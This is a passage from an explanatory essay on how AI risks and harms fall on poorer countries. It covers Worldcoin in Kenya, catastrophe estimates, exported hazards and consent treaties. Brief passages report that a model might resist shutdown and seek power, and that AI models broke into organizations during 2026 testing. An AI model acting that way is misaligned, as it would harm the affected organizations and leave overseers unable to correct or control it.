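Worldcoin, now called World, is a more recent example. The company, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, scans people's irises to prove that they are human. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review's *Deception, exploited workers, and cash handouts* (2022) that it had recruited about half a million test users, many of them in poorer countries, and had used their data to improve its software. The company had also recruited in Europe. Kenya suspended the scans in August 2023, after crowds had lined up to be scanned in exchange for cryptocurrency worth about $50. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that the company had not carried out a proper data protection assessment and had used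 the payment to induce consent. The court ordered it to delete the data, but by then it had already scanned hundreds of thousands of Kenyans.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues from the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, describes a medical trial in Nairobi that a Kenyan ethics committee approved before it began. An OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes, while the clinicians kept the final decision. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but there was no statistically significant difference between the groups in whether patients later said they felt better. The study does not fit the idea of ethics dumping well, because the model was already on sale in rich countries and the clinics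 wanted the tool. However, staff of the company that made the model helped to evaluate it.

Two cases are too few to show how often companies test immature AI on poorer people. Both also come from a country with a data protection regulator, ethics committees and courts that were willing to act. A trial in a country without them might leave no public record.

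## How would a global AI catastrophe fall on different countries?

The break-ins during AI testing in 2026 harmed a limited number of organizations. A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or lasting worldwide damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the best guides to who would suffer are expert judgment and the record of past pandemics, cyberattacks and food crises.

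### Routes to catastrophe

People could misuse AI deliberately. A terrorist group might use a model to design a deadlier virus, or attackers might use one to shut down power grids and hospitals.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) explains how a loss of control could cause harm that nobody intends. Developers find it hard to specify which behavior to reward in training, and human raters sometimes approve of the wrong behavior by mistake, so the model may learn a goal its developers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a capable enough model might resist shutdown and seek power.

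AI could also start a war or make one worse. Automated weapons reduce the number of soldiers a government has to risk, which makes attacking politically easier. If automated systems on both sides misread a signal, they could exchange several rounds of strikes before a commander stepped in.

Competition makes each route more likely, because a company or army that fears a rival has a reason to skip safety checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the automation of AI research, which could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them.

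### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the answers of people who came to a Harvard talk on the subject, whose median estimate before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent. That audience was probably more worried than most people, so the result mainly shows how much estimates depend on who is surveyed.

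Some of the people building AI also estimate a high risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

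The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The experts estimated the chance of each kind of catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

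| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks in the study had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and all 24 had at least a 5 percent chance even with them. These percentages can't be added together, because one event could fall under several risks and one catastrophe could set off another. A large enough financial loss also counts as a catastrophe, so a 12 percent chance of catastrophe is not a 12 percent chance of a million deaths.

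The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other people, and each rated only the risks they knew best. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, partly because those figures are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, which is a higher threshold.

Estimates for the models that exist now are lower still. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication,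 though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had access to much more internal data, also rated the catastrophic risk as low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible with the Delphi estimates, which cover every developer and the years to 2030.

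Some critics think such numbers mean very little. Harford (*The problem with P(doom)*, 2026) compares giving one to making up a number, and Shendruk (*Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026) objects that no data support them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI poses many real risks but dismisses the idea that it will kill everyone by 2030 (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Hubinger's estimate covered a decade, so it could still hold even if Marcus is right about 2030.

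However, weak evidence doesn't show that the risk is small. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. The estimates suggest that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are much too rough to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance.

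### Exposure, vulnerability and recovery

Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, such as a virus, from exposure, which is whether it reaches people, and vulnerability, which is how badly it hurts them when it does. Countries also differ in their capacity to recover. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable different industries and groups were, and the experts rated AI users and the general public most vulnerable. The researchers did not ask about countries, and 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America, which together have about a sixth of the world's people.

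The $100 billion financial threshold can also exclude severe disasters in poor countries. An event that destroyed a year of Malawi's economic output would cost far less than that, so it would count as a catastrophe only if it killed enough people or did enough damage of another kind.

A new virus could reach nearly every country within weeks, so differences in exposure would be fairly small. Vulnerability would differ more. A review of COVID-19 studies in developing countries, led by the economist Andrew Levin, found that an infected person there was about twice as likely to die as an infected person of the same age in a rich country. But poorer countries have younger populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so about 0.5 percent of infected people died in both groups of countries.

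A virus designed to kill young adults too would remove much of that protection. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed many young adults. It killed about 0.65 percent of Americans and an estimated 4 to 6 percent of people in British India, where hospitals were weak and the harvest also failed that year.

Recovery from COVID-19 was also unequal. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

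Rich, connected countries have more to lose from a cyberattack. Experts in the Delphi study rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and agriculture as among the less vulnerable. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, mostly in countries where large organizations could afford the product.

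Old software can make the same attack worse in poorer countries. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through Windows computers that lacked a security fix Microsoft had issued two months earlier. It hit Britain's health service hard, so the problem is not limited to poor countries, but unlicensed software, which often lacks such fixes, is more common there. An industry group estimated in 2018 that 56 percent of the software on personal computers in the Middle East and Africa was unlicensed, against 16 percent in North America. Kenya also depends heavily on one mobile payment system, M-Pesa, and many users have no bank card to use if it fails.

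A nuclear war could kill most of its victims far from the fighting. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modeled a war between the United States and Russia in which smoke blocks sunlight and cools the climate, harvests fail and countries stop exporting food. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die, mostly of hunger. Countries that import much of their food would be in trouble as soon as trade stopped. Egypt, for example, bought about 80 percent of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine before 2022. But the cold would damage crops most in the north, including in Russia and much of the United States, and wealth would not be much protection for countries whose harvests failed. Australia would fare comparatively well.

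AI could also make smaller wars deadlier. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues note that armed conflicts are most frequent in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and that foreign powers already supply drones to some of the fighters. They expect better autonomous weapons to spread in the same way. They also worry that AI surveillance could help dictators stay in power, especially where courts and civil society are too weak to resist.

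It is harder to say who would suffer most from a loss of control. A model that spread through computer networks would reach connected countries first, but those countries also have most of the engineers who could shut it down.

Governments need money to recover from any of these disasters. According to the International Monetary Fund, rich countries' extra spending and tax relief during the pandemic came to about 12 percent of a year's output by late 2021, compared with about 3 percent in low-income countries. A catastrophe that hit rich countries hard would also reduce the aid, loans and medicines they send abroad.

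### An illustration

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 1 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. The catastrophe would kill about 82 million people, and multiplying that by 0.1 percent gives about 82,000 expected deaths. These inputs are illustrative, but 0.1 percent is within the range forecasters gave for an event about ten times as deadly.

The leading developers are based in the United States and China, which together have about 1.75 billion people. The other 6.45 billion people live elsewhere, so if everyone is equally likely to die, 79 percent of the expected deaths would be outside those two countries. The table shows how the total divides if death rates differ.

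| Assumption | Expected deaths in the US and China | Expected deaths elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Same death rate everywhere | 17,500 | 64,500 (79%) |
| Death rate twice as high elsewhere | 9,800 | 72,200 (88%) |
| Death rate twice as high in the US and China | 28,800 | 53,200 (65%) |

In all three cases, most of the expected deaths fall elsewhere because most people live elsewhere. In the first case, someone in Malawi faces the same risk as someone in California.

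The gains from AI are much less equal. The consultancy PwC forecast in 2017 that China and North America would receive about 70 percent of AI's boost to the world economy in 2030. Per person, that is roughly eight times what the rest of the world would get. The forecast is old and measures economic output, not profit. Profits could be even more concentrated, since a few companies own the leading models and control most of the chip market.

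Expected deaths also don't reflect how concentrated the losses would be. A 1-in-1,000 chance that 82 million people die, with no deaths otherwise, has the same expected toll as 82,000 certain deaths. A government that treated the two as equivalent would overlook the collapse of hospitals, trade and public order that 82 million deaths at once would bring.

### Extinction

If AI killed everyone, no country would do better than another. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction means about 8.2 million expected deaths, a hundred times as many as in the illustration. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) to explain why even a small reduction in the risk would be worth the effort, although he is unsure how worried to be.

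If an AI catastrophe caused human extinction, people in countries with younger populations would generally lose more years of life. The median age is about 16 in Niger and about 49 in Japan. If extinction came tomorrow, a typical person in Niger would lose around 50 years of expected life, compared with fewer than 40 for a typical person in Japan.

Even if a global AI catastrophe killed people in every country at the same rate, the earlier division of control and benefits would still have been unfair. A few companies and governments decide how fast to build more capable models and when to stop. Their shareholders and citizens would have had years of higher incomes before the disaster, while many of the other victims would have gained little.

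Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the value that many ethnic communities in the Global South place on caring for their descendants. This gives poorer countries a reason to speak up about extinction, but it doesn't show that they would lose more from it, since people elsewhere care about their descendants too.

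### Are poorer countries only bystanders?

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries outside the United States, China and Europe can do more about catastrophic AI than people assume. Some could host the data centers that train advanced models, which would let their governments set conditions. Developers might also depend on human raters in these countries, and local engineers could adapt freely available models in dangerous ways, so local regulation has some importance. Poorer countries have also shaped international rules before, for example by arguing that public health should come before drug patents.

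Some of these sources of influence are stronger than others. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to bargain for AI chips. Data workers have much less leverage, as Meta showed when it moved its moderation contract away from Sama in Nairobi. International negotiation looks more promising for countries with neither chips nor cheap power, because they can act together. But it is slow, and the United States and China could refuse to sign an agreement.

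In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, a paper on global justice, Jones (2023) argues that researchers who study catastrophes have concentrated on individuals who make a terrible mistake or deliberately cause mass death. She says they should also ask who benefits from the systems that create the danger, and who would lose from measures to reduce it. Her main example is climate change. The United States produced about 25 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3 percent, yet poorer countries are among the most vulnerable to warming.

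The comparison between climate change and AI works better for who creates the risk than for who suffers from it. Scientists can observe that warming harms hot, poor countries more, whereas an AI catastrophe might cripple the richest ones first. Jones's question about preventive measures applies more easily to AI. She points out that turning food crops into ethanol to cut emissions raised food prices for poor communities. Strict limits on advanced AI could likewise leave the countries that already have it permanently ahead.

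Supporters of faster development reply that delay would also lead to deaths, mostly in poor countries. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, more than half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. If advanced AI could prevent 1 percent of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 48,000 more deaths. If the extra year of safety work halved the risk in the illustration, it would save 41,000 lives in expectation, so the delay would be slightly harmful overall. But if the 0.1 percent risk were a risk of extinction, halving it would save about 4.1 million lives in expectation.

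The answer depends mainly on how much safer a delay would make AI, which nobody knows. The 1 percent figure is also a guess, and it assumes that the benefits would reach poor families quickly, though COVID-19 vaccines did not. Delaying new frontier models would not take away existing ones, such as the model that helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer errors. The reply is a good reason to speed up useful medical tools, but a weaker reason to race to build more capable models.

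### How this differs from a polluting plant

A country cannot keep out an AI catastrophe the way Chatham County kept out a landfill. It could ban a foreign model, but a virus that somebody designed with the model would still cross its border.

The people living near Warren County's landfill knew they were the ones at risk, so they could protest and sue together. Depending on how an AI catastrophe happened, its victims could be the elderly, city dwellers who depend on the power grid, or people in countries that import their food. Billions of people have some reason to object to the risk, but few have a stronger reason than their neighbors, which makes it hard for them to organize.

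Engineers can study how often landfills leak or mines collapse, and the repeated collapses at Rubaya showed the danger there. AI has never caused a catastrophe, and no one has a reliable way to turn incidents like the break-ins during testing into a yearly probability. Insurers would therefore struggle to set a price, and regulators to say what level of risk a developer had reached.

An AI company could also go bankrupt long before it had compensated the families of 82 million people, whereas Samsung and RCA still existed when workers blamed their factories for making them ill. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or claim compensation.

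## Is exporting risk acceptable if the receiving country gains?

People who accept a risk from abroad can end up better off than if they had refused it, unless a catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit. A country that turns away every dangerous industry may keep its people in poverty, which also endangers them.

### The case for accepting more risk

Suppose a factory job carries a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year and pays $1,000 a year more than farm work. If the worker's family spends the extra money on clean water, malaria treatment and a midwife, the yearly chance that one of them dies might fall by 1 in 500. The job would then make the family safer overall, even though it is far more dangerous than most factory work in a rich country.

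Rich countries once accepted similar risks for economic gain. At the worst point in the building of the US transcontinental railroad, about three in every 1,000 workers died each year, and the railroad helped make the country prosperous. Insisting on American safety standards in Kenya today could deny Kenyans a route to prosperity that Americans took. Higher standards also raise the cost of hiring in poor countries, so companies that came for low costs may leave.

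The receiving country's gain is a good argument for exporting risk when the money reaches the person at risk. On the railroad, it often did not. Many workers on the western section were Chinese immigrants, who could not become citizens, so much of the later prosperity went to other people.

### The World Bank memo

On 12 December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo suggesting that the Bank encourage polluting industries to move to poorer countries. *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991) gave three reasons.

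Summers measured the harm from pollution by the income people lose through illness and death, so a given amount of pollution costs least where wages are lowest. He called the logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable". By the same measure, a year off work with PTSD costs about $5,500 for a moderator on Sama's pay in Nairobi and $90,000 for an American moderator who earns that salary. Sending the violent videos to Nairobi would remove 94 percent of the measured harm even though the worker there is just as ill, because a wage reflects what an employer will pay for someone's time rather than how bad it is for that person to be sick.

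Summers then argued that the first increments of pollution probably do little damage, so clean places can absorb more of it with little harm. He called thinly populated African countries "vastly UNDER-polluted". His argument may hold for smoke, but it is less convincing for poisons that build up in soil and bodies. For data centers, the same reasoning would support building in places with water to spare. Querétaro has none to spare, since users already take more from its main aquifer than rain replaces.

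His last reason was that people care more about a clean environment as they get richer. A one-in-a-million change in the risk of prostate cancer matters more where men live long enough to get it than where 200 of every 1,000 children die before age five. That is fair for small risks, but the risks at a toxic dump may not be small.

Summers ended by predicting that critics would appeal to rights, morality, social concerns or inadequate markets, and remarked that they could use the same objections against "every Bank proposal for liberalization". Anyone who condemns trade in pollution therefore has to explain why ordinary trade is different. One answer is that a company exporting toxic waste is paying to be rid of the danger itself, while a shirt can be made without anyone falling ill. The objection to trade in pollution also applies to shirts made in a factory that locks its fire exits.

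Someone leaked the memo to The Economist, which published it in February 1992 and found its language crass. Summers apologized. The economist Joan Martinez-Alier later summed up the memo's principle as "the poor sell cheap", according to EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' Principle* (2013). Left Business Observer attributes the text to both Summers and his colleague Lant Pritchett. The headline of Mokhiber and Weissman's *Memo Misfire* (1999) puts "spoof" in quotation marks.

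Even if the argument was meant as irony, it is worth answering because it resembles a standard economic test, which asks whether total gains exceed total losses. A policy can pass that test even if the losers get no compensation. For both countries to gain, the exporter has to pay enough to cover the damage, and the money has to reach the people living beside the dump. Summers wrote of "trade", which implies payment, but none of his three reasons depends on those people being paid.

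### Can a deal that helps both sides be worse than no deal?

A stronger defense starts with deals that do benefit both sides. The philosophers Alan Wertheimer and Matt Zwolinski have discussed the non-worseness claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines in its entry on exploitation. Suppose a company has a right not to deal with a worker at all. According to the claim, if the company offers a deal that benefits them both, the worker consents and nobody else is harmed, then making the deal cannot be morally worse than staying away.

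OpenAI had no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi. If it had kept the labeling in California, few people would have accused it of wronging Kenyans, though the Kenyan workers would not have had those jobs. This makes it hard to explain why hiring them on poor terms is worse than not hiring them. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes the economist Joan Robinson's remark that being exploited is a small misery compared with not being exploited at all.

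Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, but they disagree about how to answer it. Some accept the comparison with no deal and conclude that ignoring poor people is worse than we usually admit. Others say the right comparison is with a fair deal. Selling a hiker lost in the desert a bottle of water for $1,000 leaves the hiker better off than no sale would, but worse off than a sale at a fair price would.

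A third group thinks that a deal can be wrong and still not worth preventing. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow a wrong to do more good. For example, a factory owner may be exploiting workers, but a boycott that closes the factory could hurt them more. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong at all, because the workers' consent is valid. Whether people in the AI supply chain can give valid consent is a separate and difficult question.

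The non-worseness claim applies only to deals that harm no outsiders, so it covers much less of the AI supply chain than it might seem to. The town of Viborillas made no deal with the data centers around it, and the companies that AI models broke into during tests had not agreed to anything. Data work fits the claim best, but even there, Tubaro found that workers' families cover part of the cost.

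### Dangers left in place to save money

The philosophical debate about exported hazards grew out of cases like asbestos, which causes cancer. Multinational Monitor (1978) reported that Amatex, a Pennsylvania company, closed a six-year-old asbestos yarn mill in 1973 while it ran asbestos plants in the Mexican border towns of Agua Prieta and Ciudad Juárez. Workers there had no respirators, nobody monitored the dust, and waste lay along the road that children took to school.

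In "Exporting Hazards" (1981), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that no company has the right to inflict harm to hold down its production costs. He stressed that the harm was physical, life-threatening, irreversible and likely, and that the workers lacked the information and medical care to foresee or detect it. The value of the job is a poor excuse for exposing workers to harmful dust, because the company could have offered the job without it.

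Some dangers cannot be separated from the benefit. A copper mine carries some risk of rockfall even with good supports, and someone has to look at violent images to label them. Other dangers remain only because removing them costs money. A moderator does not have to watch such material for eight hours a day, and a developer can seal off a test network before telling a model to launch an attack. The benefit can help to justify the first kind of danger, but not a danger that the company could remove while still providing the benefit.

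The line between them is not sharp, as the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette pointed out in reply to Shue. Almost any risk can be reduced further by spending more money, and rich countries do not insist on spending it. American regulators generally did not require safer technology when the annual risk to the public was below about one in a million. A flat ban on harming people to save money would therefore rule out much of what rich countries allow at home.

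Even so, she rejects what she calls the isolationist strategy, the view that a company owes people abroad only what their own law requires. She considers four defenses of it:

- **Social progress.** Exporting hazards may make most people better off. She replies that unequal protection is acceptable only if it also benefits the people who get less of it.
- **Countervailing benefits.** A dangerous job may be better than none. She replies that people have a right to physical security that benefits cannot simply outweigh, and that the benefits often go to others. Between 50 and 70 percent of the pesticides used in poorer countries went on export crops, so the farm workers took the risk and rarely ate the food.
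- **Consent.** The workers agreed. She doubts that people with little information and few other jobs can agree freely.
- **Reasonable possibility.** A company that pays for safety alone may lose to rivals that don't. She finds this one persuasive, and concludes that citizens of rich countries should press for export controls and boycott companies that use unsafe technology abroad.

Some evidence suggests that pressure changes at least what companies promise. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* (Castleman, 2016) reports that after the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster in India, leading corporations announced that they applied the same standards of protection worldwide. Castleman argues that they should also take responsibility for their suppliers and contractors. This matters a great deal for AI developers, because they own few of the mines or labeling offices they depend on.

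### A $10 million safeguard

Suppose a company skips a $10 million safeguard at a plant abroad and pays its workers $2 million more than it would have paid at a safe plant. The company saves $8 million. The workers gain if the harm from the extra danger, valued in dollars for simplicity, is less than $2 million.

| Cost of the danger to workers | Workers' gain or loss | Company's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
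| $1.5 million | +$0.5 million | +$8 million | +$8.5 million |
| $6 million | −$4 million | +$8 million | +$4 million |
| $12 million | −$10 million | +$8 million | −$2 million |

If the danger costs the workers $1.5 million, both sides gain from skipping the safeguard, but the workers get only 6 percent of the total gain. A raise of $5.75 million instead of $2 million would have split the gain equally, at $4.25 million each.

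If the danger costs $6 million, there is still a total gain, but the workers are $4 million worse off than they would be with the safe plant. They might take the job anyway. If the safe plant would be worth $7 million more to them than their next-best work, the dangerous one leaves them $3 million better off than no plant. A defender of the non-worseness claim would point to the $3 million gain, while Shue's argument concerns the $4 million loss.

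If the danger costs $12 million, skipping the safeguard is wasteful, but the company profits from skipping it as long as the workers do not know the risk or cannot turn the job down.

An equal split is only a rough guide to fairness. If the hiker in the desert values survival at $1 million and pays $1,000 for water, the hiker gets 99.9 percent of the gain, but nobody would say the hiker exploited the seller. Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price people would agree on in a competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. By that standard, informed workers with other offers would want at least $6 million to accept a danger that costs them $6 million.

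The company may reply that it does not have $8 million to share, because competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers. This is often true of outsourcing firms that depend on one or two clients. The claim is less plausible for companies at the top of the AI supply chain, some of which have few competitors. Where competition is the obstacle, a rule that binds every competitor can make the safer plant affordable.

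### Do the people at risk get the gains?

Data work can pay well by local standards. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that average salaries at Sama's Nairobi center were 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, plus health care and a pension. Most of the data workers whom Pidoux and colleagues surveyed earned less than the national average. Pay can be above the minimum wage and still below the national average, and for a young person without a formal job, the minimum wage is probably the closer comparison.

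A randomized trial gives better evidence than a comparison of wages, because people who get good jobs might have done well anyway. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) randomly assigned applicants to training, training plus a referral for a job at Sama, or a control group. Innovations for Poverty Action, which carried out the research, reports a sample of 1,115 low-income young people between 2016 and 2020. The trial cannot show whether pay made up for the psychological harm that moderators later described, because it tested Sama's programs as a whole and an average can hide harm to a smaller group within the company.

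Poor countries can also benefit from finished AI models. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced the results of a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of 48 classrooms to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. That is more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries.

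The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests, which makes the result more trustworthy. But the other classrooms had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from using computers or working in pairs. Students who started with stronger math skills also gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one below. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges that the tool needs to do more for students who are behind.

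These students did not moderate videos in Nairobi or dig coltan at Rubaya. Their progress is a good reason to make the tutor widely available, but it does not help a moderator with PTSD. The tutor would teach just as well if moderators had shorter shifts and better care, so the students' progress cannot justify the dangers that companies leave in place to save money. The students are also exposed to catastrophic risk, but like the clinicians in Nairobi, they gained from an existing model, not a riskier new one.

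### Why governments compete for the work

A government can count new jobs the day an outsourcing center opens, but illness among the workers may take years to appear and rarely shows up in official figures. Kenya also has far more young people looking for work than formal jobs. Competition for jobs also leads governments to offer tax breaks for data centers.

Suppose Kenya required the $10 million safeguard and a neighboring country did not. The company could save $10 million by choosing the neighbor, so each government has a reason to waive the rule. If both waive it, neither has an advantage, and workers in both countries are less safe. For this reason, Shue thought poorer countries could not be expected to set strict standards alone. Shrader-Frechette answered that protecting citizens is more a government's job than a company's. If companies had the main responsibility, she argued, unwilling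 ones could ignore it and governments would have no mandate to stop them. Both points are reasonable, and together they support standards that several countries adopt at once.

Governments also want investment, not only jobs. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) describes at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and technology companies since 2023. Microsoft has a role in agriculture, and Amazon is expanding into public infrastructure. A government that hopes for such investment has a reason to avoid a public fight with the industry over working conditions. When former moderators sued Sama, the company took the matter to Kenya's president.

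The agreements and negotiations behind many of these deals remain largely hidden from the Kenyan public. Secrecy can help a government bargain, since a company may offer better terms if other countries cannot see them and demand the same. But it also prevents Kenyans from checking what their government gave up and whether the people who took the risks received any of the gains.

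## Can the people exposed consent?

Kenyans cannot agree to the terms of a deal that their government keeps secret. Consent to a risk is valid only if the person knows roughly what the danger is, can refuse without being ruined, and has the authority to decide. Adults have that authority over risks to themselves, but to accept a risk for other people, they need some right to speak for those people.

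### Who has agreed to what?

Diggers at Rubaya know that the hillsides collapse, and a survey could tell them which slopes are most dangerous. Their main problem is that refusing the work is hard, because other paid work is scarce in a war zone. Adult diggers also have no authority to accept the danger for the children who work there, and a hungry family that sends a child to the pit is hardly choosing freely.

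Data workers usually have better alternatives than diggers but worse information about the job. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "customer service representative". Moderators can leave when they learn what the work involves, but even on the first day they may already have given up another job, so staying for two years doesn't necessarily show consent. Workers on contracts of a few weeks are in no position to ask for easier material, and confidentiality agreements keep workers from warning new recruits.

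These faults would be cheap to fix. An outsourcing firm could describe the material accurately and pay a month's wages to anyone who quits in the first few weeks. If most recruits still stayed, their consent would mean much more.

With data centers, it is unclear who has the authority to consent. No resident of Viborillas can accept a data center on behalf of the town, and state officials who want investment may not represent the people whose taps run dry. A local vote would be better, although a majority living across town could outvote the families beside the generators. Residents also lacked information, since the centers did not have to file environmental reports.

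Nobody asked the organizations that AI models broke into during tests for their consent. The testers could not have asked in advance, because they did not know which organizations a model would attack. People in this position can at most consent to a general practice, such as testing under certain safeguards, and nobody offered them that choice either.

### Does danger pay show consent?

Economists often treat higher pay for dangerous work as a sign that workers accept the danger. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick notes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people in risky jobs receive this extra pay whether or not an accident happens.

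The factory job described earlier pays an extra $1,000 a year for a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of death, or $2 million per expected death. If the company told workers that the chance was only 1 in 20,000, they would accept $100 a year at the same rate. They would seem to have consented to the job's danger, but they would have agreed to only a tenth of it.

Poverty lowers the extra pay workers will accept for a risk, even when they know the risk. Someone who needs money for food might take a dangerous job for $200 extra, while someone with savings would hold out for $1,000. The danger is the same, so the lower price mostly reflects how badly the first worker needs cash. Summers's memo treated such low prices as a reason to send pollution to poor countries.

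Extra pay is decent evidence of consent when workers know the risk and have other offers. A moderator who learned only after starting work that the job involved watching sexual material cannot have agreed to a price for it.

### Consent between governments

In 1988, thousands of drums of Italian toxic waste turned up in Koko, a Nigerian port town, where a landowner had rented out his yard for about $100 a month. His neighbors had not consented. The Basel Convention, which governments adopted the following year, requires consent from the importing country's government, not from the people living near the waste. The exporting country must describe the waste in writing, and the importing government can accept, set conditions, ask for more information or refuse. The waste may not leave until the exporting country receives written consent.

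A country can't reliably refuse waste when the shipping documents misdescribe it. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent 103 containers to the Philippines labeled as recyclable plastic, and inspectors found household garbage inside. In 2016 a Philippine court ordered the waste returned. Canada took back the remaining 69 containers in 2019, after the Philippine government threatened to leave them in Canadian waters.

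Members of the convention also came to doubt that consent was enough, because a poor government or a corrupt official might accept waste that harmed the population. An amendment in force since 2019 bans hazardous waste exports from richer countries to poorer ones even if the importing government agrees. The amendment binds only the countries that have accepted it.

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in dangerous chemicals, including many pesticides. Each member country declares whether it will accept imports of the chemicals on a shared list, and exporting countries must make their companies follow that decision. A country that refuses to import a chemical must also stop making it for its own use, which prevents it from using safety as an excuse to protect local producers.

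Every member must agree before a chemical is added to the treaty's list. Since 2006, a few countries, including some that mine or use chrysotile asbestos, have blocked its listing. Countries can still ban it on their own, but the treaty does not require exporters to wait for an importing country's consent.

### Indigenous peoples and the right to say no

Free, prior and informed consent gives the decision to a community instead of a national government. Under the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should seek this consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous lands. The declaration also rules out relocating Indigenous peoples, or storing hazardous materials on their land, without their consent. It is not a treaty, so its force depends largely on national law.

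People disagree about whether consent includes a veto. In Canada, some regard it as a veto over development and others as a framework for reconciliation, while an overview on the legal site Mondaq concludes that the truth is somewhere in between. A Canadian court found that British Columbia had breached the declaration's standard by registering mining claims automatically, without first consulting the Indigenous peoples affected, according to Lexpert's *What does free, prior, and informed consent in mining mean*. But Amnesty International (2025) reports that a new federal law lets the Cabinet bypass consultation rules to speed up projects "in the national interest".

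Mining companies tend to promise a consent process but keep control of its outcome. The industry's main international association, the ICMM, accepts that some projects may go ahead where "full consent is not obtained", a position that First Peoples Worldwide (2024) considers incompatible with the declaration. The Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) objected to the final draft of another industry standard because it made respecting a refusal optional. Most of the 43 mining companies that Oxfam reviewed had no policies in line with international standards (*Indigenous leaders call on companies to respect their right to say “no”*).

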